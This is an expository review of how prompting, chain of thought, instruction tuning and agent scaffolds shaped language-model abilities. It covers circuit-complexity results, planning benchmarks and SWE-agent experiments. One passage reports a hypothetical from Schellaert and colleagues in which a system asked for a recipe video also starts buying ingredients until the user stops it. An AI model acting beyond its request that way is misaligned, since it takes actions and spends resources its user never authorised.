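Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 opening phrases on MultiArith. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 per cent and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8, close to the 17.7 with no phrase. The nine phrases that encouraged reasoning gave between 45.7 and 78.7. So the meaning of the prompt mattered, unlike in most of Webson and Pavlick's tests. But phrases with much the same purpose still gave very different results. "Let's think" gave 57.5, about 21 points less than "Let's think step by step."

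### Why writing adds computation

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network then processes the result at each position separately. The number of layers is the same for an easy question and a hard one. A longer question adds positions, but the model processes them in parallel, so the number of successive stages before the first token of the answer stays the same.

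Nye and colleagues proposed the scratchpad to get around this limit. Each token the model writes starts another pass from the bottom layer, and that pass can use the text written so far. A model with 100 layers that writes 50 tokens before its answer makes 51 passes, so it can carry a calculation through as many as 5,100 layers in sequence. Writing out a result also turns it into an exact symbol, which may keep small numerical errors from building up.

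The content of the extra tokens matters. Wei and colleagues had the 137-billion-weight LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. With the dots, it scored 6.4 per cent on GSM8K, about the same as the 6.5 per cent it got by answering immediately. It scored 14.3 per cent when it wrote out its steps. The dots gave the model extra passes but recorded no results. Holtzman and Tan point to later work in which models used extra computation without spelling out their reasoning, so the result with dots need not hold for every model.

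Another version put the reasoning after the answer. The examples still showed the same method, but the model's reasoning could not affect its answer. This version scored 6.1 per cent. If worked examples helped only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge, they should have helped here too.

### The parity of a string of bits

The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The coin task is a parity problem, since two flips cancel out, and so is Web of Lies, since two accusations of lying do as well. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) includes a parity task in which the model has to return the answer and nothing else. One of its strings is

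1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0

The eight-bit string contains five 1s, so its parity is 1. To give that as its first token, a model has to combine all eight bits in a single pass. If the bits are random and the model leaves out even one, its answer is no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit is equally likely to reverse the result or leave it unchanged.

The model can instead write out the parity so far for each bit. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (2025) trains models on this format, with the whole string first and then the running parities.

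| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry in the lower row depends only on the entry before it and the bit above. The model writes 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. The third entry is 0 because the previous parity and the new bit are both 1. The last entry is the answer. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this procedure needs only one bit of memory and reads each bit once. The rule is the same for 8 bits as for 8,000, although the model must find its place in the string.

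LaMDA's results on the coin task fit this account. On problems with two possible flips, the 137-billion-parameter model scored 99.6 per cent when it wrote its reasoning before the answer. It scored 49.0 per cent when it answered at once, 50.7 when it wrote dots first, and 50.2 when it wrote the reasoning after the answer.

### What transformers can compute with and without steps

Theorists have made the argument about layers precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many operations must happen one after another. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when their depth stays constant however long the input is. Each gate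 may take any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input's length. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, if its internal numbers have about log *n* bits of precision for an input of length *n*. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) attributes this limit to the transformer's highly parallel design, which also makes training at massive scale practical. The limit holds for any weights, so better training could not remove it.

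Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the limit on what a transformer can compute changes when it can write intermediate tokens before answering.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most those that need memory of about log *n* |
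| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages, and at most the context-sensitive ones |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine can recognise by reading one symbol at a time and switching between a fixed number of states. (Context-sensitive languages are a much larger class.) Running parity is such a machine, with the states "even" and "odd". Merrill and Sabharwal's proof has the transformer write down the machine's state after each symbol. Attention looks up the next symbol, and the small network in the layer applies the rule that gives the next state. They then extend the construction to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If t(*n*) is the number of tokens written, the result is

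TIME(t(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(t(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(t(*n*) + log *n*)

With t(*n*) tokens, a transformer can do whatever a Turing machine can do in t(*n*) steps (the left-hand side), but it can't solve anything that needs more than about t(*n*) + log *n* units of memory (the right-hand side).

The constructions behind these results assume an idealised form of attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects, and a slightly more general version of layer normalisation, a standard component. The upper limits hold with or without these changes. The claim that linear steps add power also depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class in which depth may grow with log *n*. Most theorists believe this conjecture. If it is true, a transformer that answers at once cannot, for example, keep track of five cups through a series of swaps of any length, but one that writes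 down the arrangement after each swap can. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is not even known whether TC⁰ equals P.

All of this concerns inputs of unlimited length. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and a large model could memorise the answer for each. Nye and colleagues made the same point about their own tasks. A theorem of this kind therefore does not predict the length at which a particular model will fail.

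Parity is in TC⁰, so the theorem does not rule out computing it in one pass. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), Chiang and Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity perfectly for strings of any length. Learning such weights through training is difficult. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) attributes this to parity's sensitivity, meaning that flipping any single bit changes the answer. When weights fit such a function, a small change to them sharply raises the training error, and the rise gets steeper as the strings get longer. A model can find the share of 1s by averaging, but it then has to turn the count into an answer that switches between 0 and 1 every time the count goes up by one. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) links this switching to the difficulty of training.

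*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows how limited one pass can be in a simpler model, a one-layer transformer with attention but no small network after it. To compute the parity of *k* bits, this model needs *k* attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms running in parallel. Eight heads are enough for the string above, but adding a bit would require another head.

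Written steps also make parity easier to learn. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) considers a harder version, where a one-layer transformer must also discover which bits count. It learns quickly only if training includes the intermediate parities. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that in experiments transformers seem to need scratchpads for multiplication as well, although multiplication is in TC⁰ too. In practice, then, models need written steps for more problems than the theorem requires.

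### Revealing a procedure and giving it room

These results suggest that "think step by step" can both reveal an ability and add one. The small models in these experiments gained little or nothing from writing steps, so a model that does gain must already have learned a useful procedure, which the prompt reveals. But the model also needs the written tokens to carry out the procedure, so the prompt adds computation too.

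The experiments come close to separating the effect of having room to write before answering from the effect of having a procedure to follow. LaMDA's scores barely moved when it wrote dots before answering, which gave it room but no procedure. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either, because the model had no room to work through the procedure first. The addition models that had learned with a scratchpad and then had to answer directly were similarly limited. Descriptions of what a model can do should therefore include whether it was allowed to write first. Text-davinci-002 could solve about four in five MultiArith problems when it wrote out its steps and about one in five when it didn't, and neither figure is the "true" measure of its ability.

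The theory supports a lasting need for steps, at least on sequential problems with long enough inputs, but not a lasting need for someone to ask for them. Merrill and Sabharwal's results depend on how many tokens the model writes, not on whether a user's request, a scaffold's instruction or its training led it to write them. In 2021 Nye and colleagues had already suggested rewarding models for right answers, with a smaller reward for longer scratchpads, so that they would learn to use the scratchpad without worked solutions to copy. Developers later trained models to reason unasked, and Holtzman and Tan trace that training back to these prompts.

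Models can also work through steps internally, without writing them as text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly on their internal numbers before writing anything. These models can do any deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist, but they caution that training may not find them. This matters for the bridge position. Experiments are needed to test whether a model learns to take the right steps by itself, on unfamiliar problems as well as practised ones.

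## Instruction training, and the claim that models only follow prompts, 2021 to 2024

GPT-3 often needed examples in its prompt because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere trained models on many written requests paired with good responses. This training, called *instruction tuning*, removed much of the need for examples. It also gave critics a new argument that a model trained to follow instructions might be able to do nothing else.

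### From examples to plain requests

Google's FLAN began as a version of LaMDA with 137 billion weights that had only been pretrained. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 public datasets into twelve types of task, such as translation and sentiment analysis. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned its entries into ordinary requests, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". A few templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. They then trained the model to make the right response a likely continuation of each request. This training took about 60 hours and fewer than 2 per cent as many steps as pretraining.

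Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general by training several versions, each without at least one type of task. For example, they tested sentiment on a version trained without any sentiment datasets. The table compares three of their results with the untuned model's.

| Task | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, five examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
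| Judging film reviews (per cent right) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |

Without examples, the untuned model did no better on the film reviews than chance, which is 50 per cent. Five examples raised its score to 92.3 per cent, so it could already judge a review once the prompt made the task clear. FLAN did just as well from a plain request. This is the first clear case of training replacing a prompting technique, although the Romanian scores show the replacement was not always complete. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the untuned model got prompts written for GPT-3 while FLAN's scores are averages over several natural instructions.

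The instructions in the training data mattered. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same questions and answers without instructions, the model averaged 37.3 on four types of unseen task, against 55.2 for FLAN. Replacing the instructions with the names of the task and dataset gave 46.6. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the practised tasks used up their capacity. Adding examples to FLAN's prompts still raised its average on every type of task.

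T0 was trained similarly, with several prompt wordings for each dataset. Webson and Pavlick's experiments included smaller models from the same family. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0 often did better without examples than models many times its size. The largest of those models was 16 times the size of T0, according to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023).

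### Training on what users ask for

FLAN and T0 learned from datasets that researchers built for testing. OpenAI instead used requests that people had typed into its models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
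2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several responses from best to worst. A separate *reward model* learned to predict which response they would prefer.
3. On another 31,000 prompts, reinforcement learning adjusted the model towards responses that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions, the figure fell to 71 per cent. The examples therefore narrowed the gap between the two models but didn't close it. Contractors even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

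These are judgements of overall response quality, so they don't show that InstructGPT could do anything GPT-3 could not. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its training. GPT-3 could do these things too, but only with more careful prompting, so training had replaced some of the work of writing prompts.

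Instruction training had not entirely removed the need for careful prompting. InstructGPT sometimes accepted a false premise in a request, much as GPT-3 had answered Lacker's nonsense questions.

### The University of Bath's statement

A strong version of the critics' argument comes from Lu and colleagues' *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* and the University of Bath's public statement about it, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt led the research, and Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath was a co-author. The team studied *emergent abilities*, which here means success at tasks a model has never come across before.

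Models can do some tasks they weren't trained for, such as answering questions about social situations. Earlier researchers had suggested that the models knew about such situations. According to the University of Bath, thousands of experiments showed that the models were instead using *in-context learning*, which few-shot prompting relies on. In-context learning, together with memory and skill with language, could explain the strengths and weaknesses of language models.

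The university counts following an instruction as in-context learning, and FLAN's scores make this reasonable. If a tuned model does as well with a plain request as an untuned one does with five examples, instruction tuning may be another route to the same ability. A tuned model's success on a new kind of question without examples is then weak evidence that reasoning has emerged by itself, because the tuning may have served the same purpose as the examples. This is a fair objection to many tests of that period.

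It also implies that, without examples or instruction tuning, a model should fail wherever memory and language skill are not enough. The untuned LaMDA's chance-level score on film reviews fits this prediction. But the same model, also without examples, scored 90 per cent on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect where guessing gives 50. One can attribute that score to memory or language skill, but the explanation is then hard to refute unless someone specifies beforehand what memory and language skill can't do.

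The university went much further, writing that language models have "no potential to master new skills without explicit instruction" and are therefore "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It also considered larger models highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. The university didn't name the models or tasks in its statement, so readers can't judge from the statement alone how well the experiments isolated in-context learning.

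Even perfect experiments of this kind would not support these conclusions. Finding no complex reasoning in one period's models does not show that later models can't have it. Tracing a success to in-context learning doesn't rule out reasoning either, since working out a rule from examples may require it. And a model that reliably follows instructions will follow harmful ones unless something stops it, a risk the university acknowledges when it warns of misuse.

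Gurevych makes a narrower claim in the statement, saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all" and that the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills. As the university describes it, the study could support this claim for the models it tested.

The claim that a model "only follows prompts" can mean that it never starts a task unasked, that the person writing the prompt supplies the solution, that the model has no ability beyond following instructions and examples, or that small changes in wording change the result. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and the evidence has supported some more than others.

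### Does a model start anything unasked?

In one sense, the claim that models only follow prompts is as true in 2026 as it was of GPT-2, because a model does nothing until a program runs it. No test of the model alone could refute the claim in this sense. It is also true of a chess program that waits for someone to begin a game, and we can't infer from it how well either one performs.

Evidence against a more interesting version of the claim would have to come from the whole system, meaning the model and its scaffold. A scaffold can call a model every hour with a standing instruction such as "look after the website", and the model's output determines which jobs get done. Whether those jobs were "unasked" depends on how broadly one interprets the instruction. A system that pursued a goal no instruction covered would refute the claim more clearly.

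A model that needs a prompt may also do more than the prompt requested. In *Your Prompt is My Command*, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023) imagine a user who photographs the inside of a fridge and asks for a recipe video. The system makes the video but also starts buying more ingredients, and the user has to stop it. The need for a prompt is therefore weak evidence that models are inherently controllable.

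### Does the prompter supply the solution?

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati argues that a prompter who keeps correcting a model's plan until it is right may be supplying the solution, through the Clever Hans effect. It therefore matters whether a person writes the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem.

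A model would provide evidence against this claim if it solved new problems from one fixed prompt that gave the rules and the goal but no part of the solution. A program would check the result. Kambhampati's group built tests of this kind. The best known uses Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time to reach a given arrangement. Suppose block C sits on block A, and the goal is to have A on B. A correct plan is to lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A and stack it on B. A plan fails if any step breaks the rules, for example by picking up a block that has another on top.

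The group also wanted to know whether a correct plan came from planning or from what Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval", piecing together an answer from similar text seen in training. They made a second version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which the actions and relations have misleading names. The rules are the same, so the new names don't affect ordinary planning software, but a model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do worse.

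*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one solved example | 34.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no examples | 62.6 | 0.8 |
| o1-preview, no examples | 97.8 | 52.8 |

GPT-4 and Llama nearly always failed once the names in the puzzles changed. InstructGPT had solved only 14 of the 600 renamed puzzles, so learning to follow instructions had not been enough to solve them. *PlanBench* (2022) concluded that the successes with ordinary names were more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning. The puzzles are not especially hard for people. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that people did substantially better than the models of the time on the version with ordinary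 names.

The last row of the table gives results for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which solved more than half of the renamed puzzles without an example or outside correction. Because the model might have seen the published names in training, Valmeekam and colleagues also tested it with random strings in their place, and it still solved 37.3 per cent.

But its planning was not robust. On 110 longer puzzles with ordinary names, each needing at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6 per cent. When the researchers made 100 puzzles unsolvable, it recognised this in 27 and still wrote a full plan for 54.

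These results changed the group's position. In their first report on o1, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), they still held that approximate retrieval alone could not solve planning in general. But they came to describe o1 as an approximate reasoner, a different kind of system from earlier language models. They continued to object that it was expensive and offered no guarantees. o1 took about 40 seconds per ordinary puzzle, while a standard planning program solved all of them in about an eighth of a second each. The group recommended a scaffold in which a separate program checks every plan and sends back errors, which also improved o1's results.

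Later models did much better on much harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools. Their prompts contained the rules, the task, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. A program checked each plan. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name with a random string. Their updated results, shown here as tasks solved out of 360, include models from 2026.

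| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning software) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps, which nobody could have put into the prompt by accident.

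Retrieval might still explain part of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld. It never did so in the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks there with random names than with ordinary ones. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's plans were close to the shortest possible. On Blocksworld, the model listed the blocks on top of each one it needed and cleared them in order, which looks like working the problem out.

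One recent result seems to point the other way. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that GPT-5.4 alone solved only 33.3 per cent of renamed Blocksworld puzzles, but solved all of them in a scaffold that had it write a formal description for a planning program to solve. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97 per cent with or without the scaffold. However, across the test's four planning tasks, the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 per cent alone, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 28. A newer and larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at planning, so something about the set-up, such as how much reasoning it did, may have lowered GPT-5.4's scores. The scores are also less certain than those of Corrêa and colleagues because another language model graded the plans.

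By 2026, the strongest models did not need a person to supply the solution to problems like these. In a particular conversation, someone who knows the answer may still supply it by repeatedly correcting the model. The prompts in Corrêa and colleagues' test contained no solutions, but they did include examples and advice, so the results don't show how well the models would have planned without that help.

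### Is there any ability beyond following instructions?

The planning tests are also relevant to the University of Bath's broader claim. A model would have to solve a problem when neither the prompt nor remembered text could provide the solution to refute that claim. New tasks with random names nearly meet this condition, at least in the domains Gemini 3.1 Pro did not recognise.

The prompt told the models to find a plan, but it did not contain the plan, so a model had to find one itself to follow the instruction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 were both trained to follow instructions and received the same kind of prompt in Corrêa and colleagues' test, but GPT-3.5 solved no tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Skill at following instructions can't plausibly explain that difference unless it includes the ability to plan, and in that case being able only to follow instructions would not limit a model much.

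Tayyar Madabushi had said people were wrong to fear that larger models would learn to reason and plan. As a forecast about language models, this failed. It may have been partly right about size, since Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably came from training specifically for reasoning, and growth alone might not have produced it. But the university's conclusion that models are inherently safe still fails, because it required that no kind of training could give them these abilities.

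These tests leave open whether models need to be told the rules of a task, because every prompt stated the puzzle's rules in full. Games that come without stated rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, test whether a model can discover them.

### How much does wording change the result?

Differences in wording matter to the extent that people actually use the wordings that fail. Schellaert and colleagues express this in a formula for how useful a model M is to a particular person h:

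V_h(M) = Σ P(t | h) · P(p | t, h, M) · v_h(M, t, p)

For each task t and prompt p, the formula multiplies the probability that the person wants the task, the probability that they would write that prompt for it, and the usefulness of the result, and then adds up these products. Suppose someone has one task and uses two wordings equally often, and the model succeeds 90 per cent of the time with one and 50 per cent with the other. If only success counts, the model's value to that person is 0.7. It rises to 0.9 if the person learns to always use the better wording, or if training makes the model do as well with the worse one. A test of whether training has reduced the need for prompting skill must therefore hold the prompts fixed while changing the model.

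If a model's results stayed the same across prompts with the same meaning, the claim about wording would be false. FLAN came close to this on film reviews, where its scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across instructions. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation was 7.9 points around an average of 78.3. Adding solved examples reduced the variation on every type of task, so they helped make FLAN reliable even where a plain request was enough to get an answer.

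Renaming is a bigger change than rewording, but it keeps the structure of the problem. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the older model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles with more and more names replaced by meaningless ones. The model solved 67.5 per cent with the original names, 47.5 per cent with half replaced and 40 per cent with all replaced. It never refused to answer, but it wrote more invalid steps as more names were replaced.

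Newer models depend less on names, as the bridge position predicts. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names with random ones, GPT-4.1 lost every task it had solved, DeepSeek-R1 lost 41 per cent, GPT-5 lost 26 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6 per cent. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It made up for the missing names with extra computation, so the small drop in its score understates how much the names had helped.

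These experiments do not quite test Chollet's argument about "rewrite" and "rephrase". A reader can infer something about what trucks do from a name like "drive". Replacing it with a random string removes that information, so even an ideal reader might need longer. "Rewrite" and "rephrase" carry almost the same information, so a difference in results between them would be better evidence that the wording acts as a search key.

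## From programs around the model to training inside it, 2022 to 2025

Until 2022, most tests of language models gave the model one prompt and marked one reply. Researchers then began writing scaffolds that called a model again and again, so that it could look something up, act on the result and try something else if that failed. People usually call a model running in such a loop an *agent*. Early agents took a lot of engineering and still failed often. By 2025 developers were training models on these behaviours, so engineers could drop some of the scaffolding.

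### ReAct's loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the loop that many later agents use. The model first writes a thought, such as a plan to look up one fact and then another, and then an action in a fixed format. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the model's input, and the loop starts again.

ReAct in effect alternates a chain of thought with actions. If A is the set of actions the scaffold can carry out, such as searching Wikipedia, ReAct enlarges it to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. When the model chooses from L, it writes a thought. The thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it joins the context for the next step, so c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought).

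Yao and colleagues tried this on Google's 540-billion-weight PaLM without further training. The prompt contained a few human-written solved examples. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. On Fever, it had to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

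| Prompt | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, with the most common of 21 answers as a fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |

Access to Wikipedia alone did not help on HotpotQA, where ReAct scored slightly below the plainest prompt. To see why, Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from ReAct and 50 from chain of thought. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56 per cent of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning caused 47 per cent of ReAct's failures, against 16 per cent for chain of thought, and sometimes the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. Searches that found nothing useful caused another 23 per cent of ReAct's failures.

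The loop helped more on tasks that nobody could do from memory. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, where a typical task is to find a sheet of paper and examine it under a desk lamp. On 134 new games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the best prompt without thoughts and 37 per cent for an older system trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of task. However, the worst ReAct prompt succeeded only 48 per cent of the time. The six ReAct prompts each contained two of the same three solved examples and differed only in which two they used and in what order.

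*ReAct* attributes the gains to mixing reasoning and acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this, concluding that performance depended on solved examples that closely resembled the test task, rather than on the mixing or the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, also affected the results.

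That can't fully explain PaLM's results, because prompts with the same example games but no thoughts did worse. However, the thoughts broke the job into subgoals, and much the same subgoals would work for a very similar job, so the examples may have supplied part of the solution. If people must write closely matching examples for every new task, ReAct is better evidence for the lasting barrier than for the bridge.

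### AutoGPT's self-written task list

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, two programs called AutoGPT and BabyAGI suddenly became popular. They also had the model choose the tasks. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes how they worked. The user supplied a goal, such as a seven-day meal plan. The program first prompted GPT-4 to turn the goal into a to-do list, which might start with research on healthy meals and end with saving recipes to a file. It then called GPT-4 on one item at a time.

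GPT-4 usually wrote a sensible list and sometimes finished individual items, but it didn't stick to the list. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept changing the first task instead of moving on to the second. The technology site Tom's Hardware tried both programs and couldn't find a practical job that either did well. By the end of 2023, most people had abandoned them.

Understanding AI suggests that the cause was compounding errors, which the computer scientist Stephane Ross had studied around 2009 with a racing game. Ross trained a neural network to copy his steering. Because he drove well, the recordings mostly showed a car near the middle of the track. When the network drifted slightly to one side, it was in a position it had rarely seen, so it was more likely to make another mistake, and before long the car left the track. GPT-4 had also learned mostly by imitation, in its case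 of text, and a long job gave it many chances to make a mistake that led to others.

If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and never recovers from an error, it finishes a 20-step job 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20) and a 50-step job 8 per cent of the time. The real figure would be lower if, as in Ross's game, one error makes the next more likely. At 99 per cent per step, the agent finishes the 50-step job 61 per cent of the time. A fairly small improvement in the model can therefore make a useless scaffold useful.

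The company StackBlitz had a similar experience. In early 2024 it tried to build a tool that writes whole apps from a single request, but the models did not write accurate enough code. Its developers tested newer models in the middle of that year and decided the product was possible. It became Bolt.new.

### Voyager's skill library

AutoGPT had no reliable way to check its work or keep what it had learned. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a scaffold that did both for Minecraft, a video game in which players explore, gather materials and make better and better tools. GPT-4 couldn't see the screen, so the scaffold described the surroundings in text. GPT-4 controlled the character by writing short programs.

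The scaffold had GPT-4 propose a task suited to the agent's current situation and record so far. GPT-4 then wrote a program for the task, and the scaffold ran it and returned any error messages, along with feedback from the game such as "I need: 2 more planks". A separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the scaffold moved on to another task.

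The scaffold saved programs that passed the check in a *skill library*, storing each one under a numerical summary of its description. For each new task, it used these summaries to find the five most closely related programs and added them to GPT-4's prompt. New programs could call old ones.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system.

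- With tasks in random order instead of GPT-4's choice, the number of items fell by 93 per cent, because some tasks came up before the character was equipped for them.
- Without the separate check, it fell by 73 per cent.
- Without the skill library, progress levelled off in the later stages.
- With GPT-3.5 writing the programs, it fell by about 82 per cent (GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many).

Replacing the model thus did about as much damage as removing an important part of the scaffold. Neither was enough without the other.

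The library's effect is clearest in a test on four new tasks in a fresh world, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it, so the library mostly saved time, reducing the rounds per task from about 26 to 36 to about 18 to 21. AutoGPT, which Wang and colleagues had rebuilt for Minecraft, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library, which supplied programs it had not managed to write within the limit. With so few attempts, only the large differences mean much.

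Lehmann and Vahdati's standard is who adapts the aid, and Voyager met it better than a scaffold that an engineer has to rewrite for each task. GPT-4 chose the tasks and wrote the skills, and its choices worked better than a list of tasks that people had designed. But people had designed the process for choosing tasks, checking the work and storing skills, and the basic commands, all for one game. GPT-4 also proposed tasks that the game doesn't allow, such as making a copper sword. Wang and colleagues expected better models and further training to remove such mistakes.

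### From SWE-agent to mini-SWE-agent

Programming became the main test for agents because a computer can check the result. SWE-bench contains 2,294 problem reports from 12 popular Python projects. The agent changes the project's code and succeeds if the tests for that problem then pass. Before agents, the best system solved 3.8 per cent of the problems. It fetched files that seemed relevant and had the model write the whole fix in one reply.

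*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that a model needs an interface designed for it, just as human programmers need one designed for them. A model can work through a Linux shell, a program that runs typed commands, but the shell has no simple way to edit part of a file and gives no warning when an edit goes wrong. SWE-agent added a small set of commands on top of the shell.

Its search commands returned a short summary, with a suggestion to search more narrowly if there were more than 50 matches. Its file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. The edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result at once. It rejected any edit that introduced certain errors and gave the reason. The scaffold shortened all but the last five observations to one line each to save space in the context window.

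With this interface, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 10.46 per cent. Yang and colleagues tested changes to the interface on 300 of the tasks, using only GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version | Solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0 |
| No solved example in the prompt | 16.3 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Full history instead of shortened observations | 15.0 |
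| Whole files in the viewer | 12.7 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Plain shell, with a solved example | 11.0 |

Three tasks make up one percentage point here, so the smaller differences could be chance. The interface as a whole was worth seven points. (Yang and colleagues also mention a gain of 10.7 points, but that is over a plain shell without a solved example, which scored 7.33.)

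One of the changes, showing search results one by one as many programs for people do, made the agent perform worse than it did with no search commands. GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every result, where a person would skim, and could use up its budget or context window doing so. A component that seems obviously helpful can therefore keep a model from showing what it can do.

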